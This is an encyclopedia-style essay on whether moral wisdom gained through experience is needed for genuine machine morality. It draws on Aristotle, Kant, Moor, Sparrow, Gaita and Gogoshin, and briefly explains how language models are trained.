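# Whether moral wisdom gained through experience is necessary for genuine machine morality

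## What are moral wisdom, experience and genuine morality?

Moral wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation morally requires and to choose accordingly. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE), called it *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom or prudence, and thought people acquire it only with time. The idea has carried over into machine ethics, the field that studies how computer systems could take account of moral considerations. Because a machine has no childhood or human-like past, some philosophers infer that it could behave morally without ever being moral. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "wisdom", "experience" and "genuine" morality.

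### A kind child and a wise adult

A forty-year-old man plays some songs he has written to his nine-year-old niece and his older sister. The songs are poor. He mentions he will give notice at work on Monday and try to make a living from music. When he asks what they thought, his niece says the songs are lovely, because she can see what he is hoping for and does not want him to be sad. His sister waits until the girl has gone to bed, then tells him she does not believe the songs will earn him a living and asks how many months of rent he has saved. She does not mention his singing voice, because he cannot help it and it has no bearing on whether he should quit his job.

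Both of them mean well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a nice child with a virtuous adult to explain what practical wisdom adds to good intentions. The child makes a mess of things more often because he lacks the knowledge to do what he intends. He may not know how to bring about a benefit, or he may be mistaken about what is beneficial. On this account, a practically wise person does not hide a hurtful truth from someone who really needs it in the belief that hiding it is kind. The niece has mistaken her uncle's momentary pleasure for his good, and she does not know what a missing salary does to a household by the third month.

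The adult's answer would change if the facts were different. If the man were dying and had recorded the songs as a present for his children, his sister would probably just name the one she liked best. A rule such as "tell the truth" does not produce both answers by itself, because someone has to notice which facts about the evening matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this capacity situational appreciation, and reports that even many deontologists, philosophers who base ethics on duties and rules, now accept that nobody can apply the rules reliably without it. A wise person also weighs considerations differently. An adolescent tends to treat the cost to himself as competing with honesty or justice, while a wise adult may see that only one consideration counts.

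Aristotle called what the niece has natural virtue. Children and even animals have good dispositions from birth, but without reason these can do harm, much as a strong body that moves without sight may fall badly. Virtue in the strict sense also requires practical wisdom, which he defines as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He distinguishes this from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, which a swindler can have as well as a judge. Practical wisdom includes having the right goal, and bad character distorts a person's view of that goal, so in his account nobody can be practically wise without being good.

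The part of Aristotle's account that matters most for machines is his observation, in Book VI, chapter 8, that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, yet nobody expects to find one who is practically wise. Mathematical objects exist by abstraction, so a bright pupil can follow a proof about triangles without experience of life. Practical wisdom deals with particular cases as well as general truths, and learning about particular cases takes experience and therefore time. The first principles of subjects such as physics also come from experience, and Aristotle suggests that the young have no conviction about these principles and "merely use the proper language".

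Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. Deliberation can also fail because a person doesn't know that all heavy water is bad, or doesn't know that this water is heavy. The niece may be sure that people who love each other should be honest, and still not see that this applies to this evening. Aristotle compares seeing it to perception, and he advises his readers to attend to the unproved opinions of older and experienced people, because experience "has given them an eye". He does not say in these chapters whether all the particulars have to come from one's own life or could come partly from other people's.

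### How a person acquires a character

Knowing what to do is of little use to someone who fails to do it, and Aristotle's account of how people come to act well starts before wisdom, with habit. Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes virtues of intellect, which grow mainly through teaching, from virtues of character, which come from habit. Habituation means acquiring a character trait by repeatedly acting and feeling as the trait requires. Aristotle argues that people have sight before they use it, but become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. In his view, human nature neither supplies the virtues nor excludes them, whereas a stone's nature rules out training it to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times.

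Russell (2023) stresses that this makes acquiring a virtue ordinary, since people get better at things through practice all the time. But playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, and facing danger makes some people brave and others cowardly, depending on how they act and what they get used to feeling. Aristotle concludes that early habits make "all the difference" and that learners need teachers.

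Habituation also shapes feeling. Aristotle takes the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as the sign of a settled character. A person who turns down a third glass of wine has the virtue of temperance if they are content to do so, but not if they resent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that modern virtue ethicists call a person who does the right thing against a contrary desire "continent", and rank continence below full virtue, at least when the difficulty of acting well comes from a flaw in the person rather than from hard circumstances.

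There is an obvious puzzle here, which Aristotle raises himself. If people become just by doing just acts, they would seem to have to be just already in order to start. He answers with grammar. A pupil can produce a correct sentence by luck or because someone whispered it to him, and he is a grammarian only when he produces it out of his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue asks for more than that. A sound wall is sound whoever built it, but an act that looks just may not be justly done. For that, the agent must meet three conditions:

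1. he must know what he is doing;
2. he must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake;
3. he must act from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle says that knowledge counts for little in possessing a virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything. People come to meet those two conditions by often doing just and temperate acts. He compares people who only theorise about virtue to patients who listen attentively to their doctor but do nothing the doctor orders.

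Suppose the niece had overheard her mother rehearsing what to tell the uncle, and repeated it to him word for word. He would hear the same truth at the same moment, and it might do him the same good. She would have done what a wise and honest person does, but not in the way such a person does it. Most disputes over machine morality are about this difference between doing a virtuous act and doing it virtuously.

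### Three senses of "experience"

In one sense, experience is practice, which means acting, seeing the results and adjusting. A lyre player hears a wrong note and moves a finger. The sister once told a colleague an unwelcome truth too bluntly, noticed that he stopped joining her for lunch, and began differently the next time. Designers of learning machines usually use "experience" in this sense too. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) describes simulated agents whose neural networks adjust their dispositions according to whether each action raised or lowered a programmed measure of flourishing, and he calls this learning from experience. He also explains *phronesis* as the wisdom from experience that a virtuous adult has and a nice child lacks, but "experience" may not mean the same thing there.

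Experience can also mean a life history, a continuous past of one's own that includes relationships, commitments and mistakes one must answer for. The sister lent her brother money fifteen years ago and kept quiet about an earlier scheme of his when she should have spoken, and their relationship will continue whatever she tells him tonight. A trainee pilot gets plenty of practice in a flight simulator but no experience of this kind, because he never has to answer to passengers for a crash.

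Felt experience is conscious experience, such as pain, pleasure, sympathy or remorse. The sister dreads the conversation and remembers being ashamed of her silence last time. A newborn can be in pain without having practised anything or having a past to answer for, so felt experience does not depend on the other two kinds.

People ordinarily gain experience in all three senses together, so Aristotle, who wrote only that length of time gives experience, had no need to distinguish them. A machine might have experience in one sense but not the others. An argument that switches between these senses can therefore seem sound when applied to people but fail when applied to a computer.

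### Three ways of needing it

In the claim that wisdom needs experience, the word "needs" is also ambiguous. It can mean that experience is causally necessary for wisdom, that is, needed to produce it. Heat is causally necessary for a clay pot in this sense, because clay stays soft until it is fired. Once the pot is hard, it no longer needs heat, and if a potter found a cold process that made clay just as hard, the result would still be a pot.

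Constitutive necessity is stronger. Military service is constitutively necessary for being a veteran because having served is part of what being a veteran is. A historian who never served isn't a veteran, even if she knows the war better than anyone who fought in it. If wisdom needs experience in this way, no other process could produce wisdom, however perfect the result looked, because part of it would be missing.

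Evidential necessity concerns what other people can reasonably believe. A patient cannot inspect a surgeon's judgement, so he asks how many of these operations she has performed. A gifted beginner might be just as good, but the patient would have no reason to think so. Experience may likewise be our only evidence that someone is morally wise, even if it is neither part of wisdom nor the only way to produce it.

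The classical material contains traces of all three. The chapter on young mathematicians reads most naturally as a causal claim. So does the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that practical wisdom "characteristically comes only with experience of life", though "characteristically" leaves some room for exceptions. Aristotle's demand for a firm character is constitutive, because an act done without one is not justly done. This makes the settled character part of acting justly, but leaves open whether the past that formed it is also part. As for evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue on the basis of a single act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

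The sentence "wisdom requires experience" can express nine different claims, because any sense of experience can combine with any kind of necessity. "Nobody learns to break bad news without first having done it badly" is a causal claim about practice, and psychologists could test it. "A person incapable of remorse has not fully understood what it is to wrong someone" is a claim about feeling and what understanding consists in. An experiment alone could not settle this second claim, and refuting the first would not refute it.

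### What "genuine" can mean for a machine

Here, genuine morality means acting well from moral understanding and for moral reasons, rather than merely producing the right behaviour. A cash machine that pays out the correct sum behaves as an honest cashier would, but people don't admire it for being honest. The philosopher James Moor made the best-known attempt to mark the steps between a cash machine and a person. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he uses "robot" for software as well as hardware and distinguishes agents as follows.

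| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety, into it | A cockpit device that warns of nearby ground |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can identify and process ethical information in varied situations, and resolve conflicts between principles | The robots of Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting |
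| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will | A normal adult human |

Implicit ethical agents have what Moor calls a built-in virtue, which comes from hardware or programming and not from habit, as virtue does in Aristotle's account. Explicit ethical agents interest him most, because people could regard them as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". This resembles Aristotle's distinction between the grammarian and the pupil who had help, but it may be weaker. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wrote that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that it may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree. An agent that acts as if it had principles could fit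 that description without choosing anything for its own sake.

None of Moor's four definitions mentions an agent's past. He lists several ways a robot might acquire knowledge of ethics (a large hand-written program, neural network training or simulated evolution) and treats the choice between them as a practical matter. His highest category includes consciousness, so his scheme has a place for felt experience, but not for practice or life history. His categories therefore leave out the point in dispute, which is whether moral wisdom must have a certain history.

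Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, called the software of their day "ethically blind" because its decisions involved no explicit moral reasoning. They classify machine morality by what designers can foresee. If designers can predict every situation a machine will meet, they can settle its responses in advance, and the machine has operational morality. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* says that a machine needs functional morality once designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs. The machine must then itself be sensitive to moral considerations in what it does. Functional morality does not imply understanding or consciousness.

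Functional morality comes in degrees. Yale Scientific describes a continuum, proposed by Wallach, with two dimensions: autonomy, or what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or what inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. Fully sentient robots with full moral agency would be at the far end. The scheme does not match Moor's exactly. Moor would class an aircraft's autopilot as only an implicit ethical agent, while Wallach and Allen credit it with some functional morality because it has autonomy, despite its low sensitivity to values. Crediting a machine with functional morality leaves open whether its morality is genuine.

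### How developers make a language model

The question now arises most often about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers gather text, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The text includes advice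 columns, novels, court judgments and quarrels. Developers filter it, but the penalty measures only how well the model predicts each token, regardless of whether the sentence is cruel or kind.

The result continues text fluently but does not yet answer questions reliably. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, many written by people. They also ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, and use many thousands of these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. Some developers use another language model to do part of the judging, based on a written list of principles. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. The reward may come from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether code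 passes its tests. In newer training, the model often takes many steps, running programs or searching for documents, before receiving any reward.

Developers normally keep the model's weights fixed while the public uses it. The model reads the user's text, produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. What a user writes influences the rest of the conversation because it remains in the text the model reads, but it does not change the weights. If the man with the songs asked such a model for advice and then resigned, the outcome would not change the weights either. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones, and developers may use records of conversations to train the next version.

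## Why might a machine without a life history not be genuinely moral?

The argument from experience fits into four lines:

1. Nothing is genuinely moral unless it has moral wisdom.
2. Nothing has moral wisdom unless it gained that wisdom through experience.
3. Machines have no experience.
4. So no machine is genuinely moral.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the three premises. Suppose some machine were genuinely moral. By premise 1 it would have moral wisdom, and by premise 2 it would therefore have had experience, which premise 3 rules out.

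The proof works only if "experience" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Chess programs that learned by playing millions of games against themselves beat grandmasters. It would be a mistake to argue that they can't play like masters because no player becomes a master without experience and a computer program has no experience. Both premises sound true because "experience" means practice in the first and conscious experience in the second, but a program can practice without being conscious.

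People can easily make the same mistake about morals. When they say that wisdom comes from experience, they often mean practice, such as making the blunt remark that lost the sister a lunch companion. But when they say that a computer has no experience, they usually mean that it has had no childhood, marriage or toothache. If premise 2 is about practice and premise 3 is about life history, a machine that has practised a great deal but has no past of its own is consistent with both premises, whether or not it is wise.

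Keeping to one sense throughout produces three different arguments, each with its own weak point.

| Sense of "experience" | Does wisdom come only through it? | Do machines lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Plausible, at least for people | Doubtful, since many systems act, register the result and adjust |
| Life history | Disputed | Plausible for present systems |
| Felt experience | Disputed | Widely believed, but hard to establish |

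The argument is stronger when it appeals to life history rather than practice, because premise 3 is then much easier to believe. But if experience is only our evidence that someone is wise, the argument shows at most that nobody has good grounds for calling a machine moral. And if premise 3 describes today's machines, the conclusion applies only to them. To show that no machine could ever be moral, a defender needs a claim about every machine anyone might build.

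### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, defends the life-history version, drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. In his main example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to give no further treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. If they do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, although in private he often put his own family first. Adam loves his father and cannot decide what to tell the doctors.

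A friend tells Adam about a phone app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. Its developers trained it on ethics journals and on interviews with professional ethicists. Adam enters the details, follows the app's suggestion and sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with two other men. Brian uses an app to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. Charles takes his car, which is making a funny noise, to a garage that a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. Nobody would call either man shallow for this. If the advice turns out to be wrong, each can tell himself that he acted sensibly on the information he had. But if Adam comes to think that letting his father die was wrong, that thought won't comfort him, because his remorse will be about what he decided, however good the app's record was.

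Sparrow explains that anybody could have done Brian's sum and the answer would be the same, but a moral problem belongs to the particular person who has it. He still thinks that Adam can't make a choice right by approving of it. If there were no right and wrong answers, Adam would have nothing to be torn about. In *The irreducible humanity of others*, Gaita likewise describes moral thinking as both personal and an effort to see things as they are, and admits that some readers will find this close to a contradiction.

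Sparrow reconciles the two by pointing to how people criticise moral thinking. They call it deep or shallow, clear-headed or sentimental, compassionate or mean. A tired accountant may add up a column wrongly, but anyone can describe the mistake without mentioning the tiredness that caused it. When a son keeps his father alive because he cannot bear an empty chair at Christmas, the sentimentality is itself the mistake, because it is a wrong way of seeing his father. Adam's character and past are therefore part of the description of his problem, and two sons given the same medical facts may not be facing quite the same decision.

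The example makes a good case that Adam should not have handed the decision over. It is less clear that this is because the app is a machine. If Adam had called a real panel of ethicists, done what the majority said and gone to bed, he would look just as shallow. Sparrow accepts that no adviser, human or artificial, can relieve Adam of responsibility for the decision. To show that machines cannot be moral, he also needs to say what human advisers have that machines lack.

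### Authority to advise

People in Adam's position rightly ask for advice, and Sparrow thinks much of what they ask for is factual, such as what Zack's life would be like if he survived, or how many patients his organs would help. Anyone who knows the facts can supply them, and anyone can explain a piece of moral theory, such as how to calculate expected utility. He thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced the same choice or a similar one, because that person can make Adam see what the choice may do to him.

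Suppose a widow who once had to decide whether to end her husband's treatment tells Adam that he will go on wondering, whichever way he chooses. A passenger on a train might repeat the same words to him from a magazine. Adam would be right to take the widow more seriously. In the phrase Sparrow takes from Gaita, she has "something to say". She stands behind her words, and her life gives them weight. A sentence that is profound when spoken by someone who has lived an exemplary life can be banal on a tea towel. Sparrow points out that if moral truths worked like scientific ones, an ethics course could consist of a short handout telling students to be honest and not to hurt people needlessly.

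Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice in which seriousness could differ from glibness. On his view, it can advise Adam only as a book can. He also makes the stronger claim that nothing would distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and that neither word applies where people cannot tell the two apart.

This last step infers what is true from what people can tell, and such inferences usually fail. A historian who cannot tell which of two letters is the forgery does not conclude that neither is. Sparrow thinks morality is different, for a reason he takes from Wittgenstein. People learn words like "wise" and "remorseful" by applying them to faces, voices and lives, so he thinks that where all of these are missing, the words cannot be applied correctly or incorrectly. But a machine's actions give people something else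 to judge. Sparrow himself grants that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and can convey more or less respect for people. If one care robot regularly noticed when patients were frightened and another walked past them, nurses would soon prefer the first. They would be distinguishing between the robots' conduct, even if they were unwilling to call the first one wise.

The authority to give moral advice and the ability to act well do not always go together. Someone seeking advice about ending a parent's life would be right not to ask a nineteen-year-old care assistant. Yet she may notice that an old man is refusing his lunch because he is ashamed of his shaking hands, and find an excuse to sit down and cut up his food. A man who has lost his family through drink can speak about drinking with more authority than most doctors and still start drinking again. So even if machines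 can never have moral authority, that alone does not show that they cannot act well for good reasons.

### A stranger on the ward

The view that moral authority comes from a life leaves open how people should regard someone whose life they know nothing about. Gaita's own best-known example is of this kind. In *Spiritual Traditions and the Virtues*, Wynn (2020) quotes his account of working, at seventeen, as an assistant on a psychiatric ward in Melbourne. Gaita admired some of the psychiatrists, who spoke sincerely of the patients' inalienable dignity. One day a nun came to the ward and talked to the patients. Her tone, expression and posture showed him that he and the psychiatrists had been condescending all along. He mentions nothing about her past except that she was middle-aged, and writes that the purity of her love convinced him.

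The argument from experience does not have to exclude her. She had a past, whether or not Gaita knew about it, and premise 2 requires only that wisdom come through experience. But the example counts against a purely evidential reading, on which a known life history is our only ground for thinking someone wise. Gaita knew almost nothing about her except how she behaved in front of him, and he thought that was enough.

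A machine's conduct might not persuade people in the same way. Wynn suggests that Gaita already believed the patients were his equals, and learned from the nun what it takes for a person to express that belief in voice and posture. If so, her lesson depended on her having a body, which fits Sparrow's emphasis on faces. Gaita had already heard from the psychiatrists that the patients were his equals, so reading it on a screen would probably not have taught him what the nun did.

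Wynn also compares the nun's love to what Thomas Aquinas called an infused virtue, one that a person receives from God and could not have acquired by habituation. The psychiatrists' professional experience had not given them this love. Anyone who accepts Aquinas's view believes that at least some virtues can come from something other than practice or the passing of years. Few designers of machines would want to rely on this view, but it shows that premise 2 is controversial even among religious moralists, for reasons unrelated to computers.

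### Remorse

Sparrow has another reason for thinking that machines cannot act morally, which applies even if they never give advice. His argument, which involves both life history and felt experience, is that no decision a machine makes is a decision *for it*, because nobody can make sense of the idea that it might feel remorse.

For Gaita, remorse is the horrified realisation of what one has become through what one has done, and of the reality of the person one has wronged. He rejects the view that its function is to stop people from repeating what they did. He notices that remorse is the only form of suffering that is not eased by the company of fellow sufferers. A patient with a broken hip may feel better for meeting others with broken hips, but a driver who has killed a cyclist through carelessness would not be helped, and might well be disgusted, by an invitation to join a group for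 drivers who had done the same.

According to Sparrow, this could apply to a machine only if guilt could blight its life, forgiveness could transform it, and it made sense to pity the machine for having become a wrongdoer. Present chatbots are far from meeting these conditions. A user may write that he followed a model's advice and lost his marriage, and the model may produce an excellent apology, but it will be unchanged when the next user talks to it. Adding a memory would not be enough, since a company could keep a complete record of the harm its product has done without the product being troubled by it.

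If remorse only helps people to behave better next time, engineers could look for another way to produce the improvement. Gaita makes a stronger claim in *Good and Evil*, his main work on the subject, where he treats remorse as a test of whether a situation is a moral one at all. *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality* reports his view that nobody can understand a situation as morally problematic unless it would make sense for the person who did the deed to feel genuine remorse. On that view, an agent that could never feel remorse would lack part of what it is to understand a wrong, and so would fall short of genuine morality however well it behaved. Whether moral understanding has to involve feeling is a large question in itself.

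Sparrow limits his conclusion to "the foreseeable future" but adds that he struggles to imagine a machine ever meeting his conditions. If a machine did come to live alongside people, and its expressions and its place in daily life gave it the moral reality that persons have, he suspects it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. But then no artificial agent could be a counterexample to his conclusion, because any that met his conditions would no longer clearly be a machine. His argument is better understood as a claim about lives, that nothing is genuinely moral unless it has a life that guilt could damage. This leaves open whether something built in a factory could come to have such a life.

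### A different adviser for Adam

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, accepts that ethics is more personal than many engineers assume, but thinks Sparrow's pessimism is premature. In Gogoshin's version of the story, Adam has lived for a long time with an AI called Hal, which has observed him so closely that it can predict most of his choices. When his father falls ill, Adam cannot decide what to do, and time is short. He considers tossing a coin but finds the idea flippant. Since nobody knows his father better than Adam does, or Adam better than Hal does, he consults Hal, aware that he will have to live with the decision and remain responsible for it.

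This Adam does seem less shallow than Sparrow's. He has thought about the decision and has not tried to pass it to someone else. Hal's advice is also about him, whereas the original app would have given the same answer to anyone who typed in the same facts. Gogoshin has shown that an adviser with no life history of its own can be useful in a personal matter if it has access to someone else's.

But Hal is good at prediction, and prediction can't settle Adam's dilemma. His messages may show that he visited his father every Sunday and that he carries a donor card, but they contain no earlier case in which he had to choose between the two loyalties. Hal could still tell him, as a good friend might, which choice fits better with the rest of his life, though that choice is not always the right one. If Adam were selfish, Hal would give him advice that suited a selfish man. Gogoshin concedes that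 Hal need not have any values of its own and that the example does not yet show what it is to be ethical.

Gogoshin and Sparrow also seem to mean different things by a dilemma. For Gogoshin, dilemmas have no clear-cut right answer, only better and worse answers for the people involved, which makes them as hard for humans as for machines. Sparrow holds that Adam can get a dilemma wrong by any standard, including ones he does not share, so part of Gogoshin's reply does not address his argument.

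Gogoshin doubts that people need to know anything about a speaker before taking a moral thought seriously. Someone may read a message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, think it over and decide to apply it at home. Sparrow is right that the towel has no authority, but the reader can judge the thought on its merits without it. If people can do this with a towel, they can do it with a machine, though they then have only a thought to consider and no assurance that the machine understands it.

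Gogoshin also separates knowing what is right from doing it. On this account, most everyday wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, and it is not obvious that machines are especially prone to these. A system that could give sound advice and reliably follow it would do something most human advisers cannot. Humans may need remorse to notice wrongs and care about them, but another kind of agent might detect moral significance, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse.

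Nobody has produced an agent that uncontroversially does this, and Gogoshin aims only to keep the possibility open. That is enough to answer someone who thinks remorse just helps to produce good conduct. Gaita would reply that an agent incapable of remorse could not be moved by the *wrongness* of anything, only by features that usually go with it, and nothing about Hal refutes him.

A common worry is that a machine's values come from its makers and so are not its own. Gogoshin replies that people's values also come at least partly from outside. On a standard philosophical account, a person's values are their own if they endorse them on reflection and act accordingly, wherever the values came from. This weakens any argument that a machine has no values of its own simply because someone gave it the ones it has. It does not show that present machines reflect on their values in this way.

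### What a firm character requires

Some Aristotelians reach a conclusion like Sparrow's but rely less on advice and remorse. They start from Aristotle's three conditions for acting justly, which are knowledge, choice and a firm character. They accept that a machine may meet the first two, now or soon, but deny that it has a firm character. Someone who praises a colleague's honesty is praising a trait that shows throughout her life, at home and at work, even when it loses her a friend. They think a present-day machine has no life in which such a trait could show.

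They make a similar point about phronesis, or practical wisdom. A person's own history teaches them which details of a new situation matter, and no fixed collection of moral truths could replace that history, so a machine can have at most a functional version of practical wisdom. They limit this claim to present and near-future machines. They allow that machines in the distant future might weigh their own happiness against that of others and set their own priorities, and that such machines could be virtuous or vicious.

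To choose an honest act for its own sake, an agent must be able to treat the act's honesty as a reason. An agent that did so with knowledge of the situation would have much of what genuine morality requires. Anyone who concedes that a machine can choose in this way, but still denies that it is genuinely moral, must therefore base that denial largely on character.

"Firm" can mean steady. Language models are steady in one way, since use does not normally alter their weights, whereas a promotion or a bereavement can change a person. But the same model may answer a moral question differently when someone rewords it. Testers can measure steadiness and engineers can try to improve it, and a machine would not need a past to have it. "Firm" can also mean that a character has formed over a life and been shown in how someone lived. A machine without a life history cannot be firm in this sense, but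 only because the definition requires one. A critic who doubts premise 2 will want a reason to accept that definition.

A different Aristotelian argument makes little use of the machine's past. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that engineers could train a system to behave as well as a nice teenager, but argue that it would get no further. Their examples are conflicts between values of different kinds. Somebody has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to hear a favourite band, which would mean a night away. An adolescent may insist that a promise is a promise, but at least some adults would forgive breaking it, given how much the concert matters. Hospitals face a graver conflict when respect for one patient competes with fairness to the others.

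Groff and Symons ask how a machine trained to follow both principles could determine which should prevail. If its designers added a third body of training to decide between them, that training might conflict with something else and need ranking too. This is a serious problem for a machine that works from a list of rules, and one of their examples is a chatbot that its developers trained on 19 rules. It is less of a problem for a network that learns to weigh considerations together, because such a network, like a person, does not need a separate rule for each conflict.

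More fundamentally, they claim that phronesis is by definition an ability that nobody can describe as a regular pattern of situation and response, whereas machine learning produces only such patterns. They acknowledge that this commits them to a metaphysics in which some of what agents do follows no regularity of any kind. A reader who thinks that human brains are also regular, if very complicated, will conclude either that humans lack phronesis too or that the definition is too strict.

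### Moral theories that ask less of wisdom

Premise 1 has so far gone unchallenged. Aristotelians readily accept it, but Groff and Symons point out that each moral theory requires something different of a moral agent. A follower of Hume or Adam Smith requires an agent to reliably feel certain sentiments, and an existentialist requires free will. Groff and Symons say that little of their own argument will be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian, neither of whom sees a theoretical need to distinguish the nice teenager from the wise adult.

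Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they do. A strict utilitarian would have to reject Sparrow's contrast between Adam and Brian, at least as it bears on the right answer. Comparing ten more years in poor health for Adam's father with the lives of three strangers gives the same result whoever does it. Zack's lectures would have supported the app, whatever Zack did at home. Estimating consequences takes knowledge of the world, but that knowledge can come from other people, just as an insurer can estimate the risk of fire without having lost a house.

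Even a utilitarian machine may need experience to judge what is good. Groff and Symons note that an agent of the kind John Stuart Mill had in mind must calculate both quantities and qualities of pleasure, and perhaps experience them too. Mill held that the people to ask which of two pleasures is better are those who know both. If that is right, a machine that feels nothing could use those people's verdicts but could not check them. It would depend on human judges, though its decisions would not necessarily be wrong. A utilitarian might also agree with Sparrow that Adam remains responsible for what he does, since holding people responsible usually has good effects.

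In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that morality has no foundation in experience. He held that the law against lying binds every rational being, so its basis cannot lie in human nature or in the circumstances of human life. His example is a man in difficulties who wonders whether to make a promise he does not mean to keep. The man would have to foresee many consequences to work out whether the lie would benefit him, but to find out whether it would be right, he need only ask whether he could will everyone in difficulties to act on the same principle. He could not, because nobody would then believe such promises and making them would be pointless. Kant has the man describe himself as "Inexperienced in the course of the world" and still able to apply the test.

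Kant comes close to reversing Aristotle's remark about young mathematicians. He thinks even the most ordinary understanding can easily reach a high degree of correctness in moral matters, and that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. The niece who praised her uncle's songs would not impress him, because she spoke out of sympathy and he gives moral worth to acts done from duty. Her age would have little to do with it. He prefers the man who feels nothing for the suffering of others but helps them because he ought to.

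Kant's account also makes it hard for a machine to be moral. He describes a shopkeeper who charges children the same price as everyone else because a reputation for fairness is good for trade. The prices are fair, but they earn the shopkeeper no moral credit because he does not charge them for the sake of fairness. A machine that always did what the moral law requires would likewise earn no moral credit unless it acted for the sake of that law, and to do so it would need a will of its own. That may be a harder condition than any that Sparrow sets, but it does not support the argument from experience, because it concerns the machine's will and not its past.

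According to *Kant and the language of reason*, Gaita thinks Kant's theory is inadequate largely because it neglects how people ordinarily talk about right and wrong, and above all about remorse. A remorseful person sees the one they have wronged as an individual. The man who makes the false promise may agree that nobody could will it as a universal law, yet hardly think about the friend whose savings he is borrowing. Readers who feel that he has missed the main point will find premise 1 and Sparrow's conclusion easier to accept than readers who think he understands perfectly well that he ought not to lie and now only needs to act on it.

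Even so, Kant writes in his preface that moral laws "require a judgement sharpened by experience", and he gives this judgement two tasks. The first is to help the law influence conduct, which people need because so many inclinations pull them the other way. An agent without inclinations might not need that help. The second is to distinguish the cases to which a law applies, which any agent would have to do, including a machine. For example, a rule against deceiving people does not settle whether silence about a brother's songs is a deception. Kant does not say in this passage how experience sharpens judgement, or whether the experience has to be one's own.

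## How does experience make people morally wiser?

Aristotle says little more than Kant about how experience sharpens judgement. Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, complain that he attributes practical wisdom to "teaching and experience" without explaining what kind of teaching or experience he means. The gap matters because practice, a life history or feeling could be what makes people wiser. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, concede that researchers still know little about how phronesis develops or how to cultivate it. Philosophers have proposed several mechanisms, though, and psychologists have tested a few common claims about age, hardship and reflection.

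### What there is to learn

A teacher in her first year has a fourteen-year-old pupil who has come without his homework for the third time. The school's rules require a detention.

The philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson and his colleagues at the Jubilee Centre in Birmingham divide phronesis into four functions, and the teacher needs all of them. The constitutive function is noticing what matters morally in a situation and what response it calls for. She uses it if she sees that the boy has been falling asleep in class since Christmas, and that this matters more than the empty exercise book. Emotional regulation brings her feelings into line with this understanding, so that her irritation at being defied gives way to worry. The blueprint function is her general idea of a good life, including what she thinks school is for. The integrative function deals with conflicts, here between kindness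 to this boy and fairness to the pupils who did the work.

The four probably don't all grow out of the same kind of experience. Glück, Bluck and Weststrate (2018) suggest in *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* that children may already be open and sensitive to emotion, some more than others, whereas learning to live with uncertainty probably takes events they have not yet been through.

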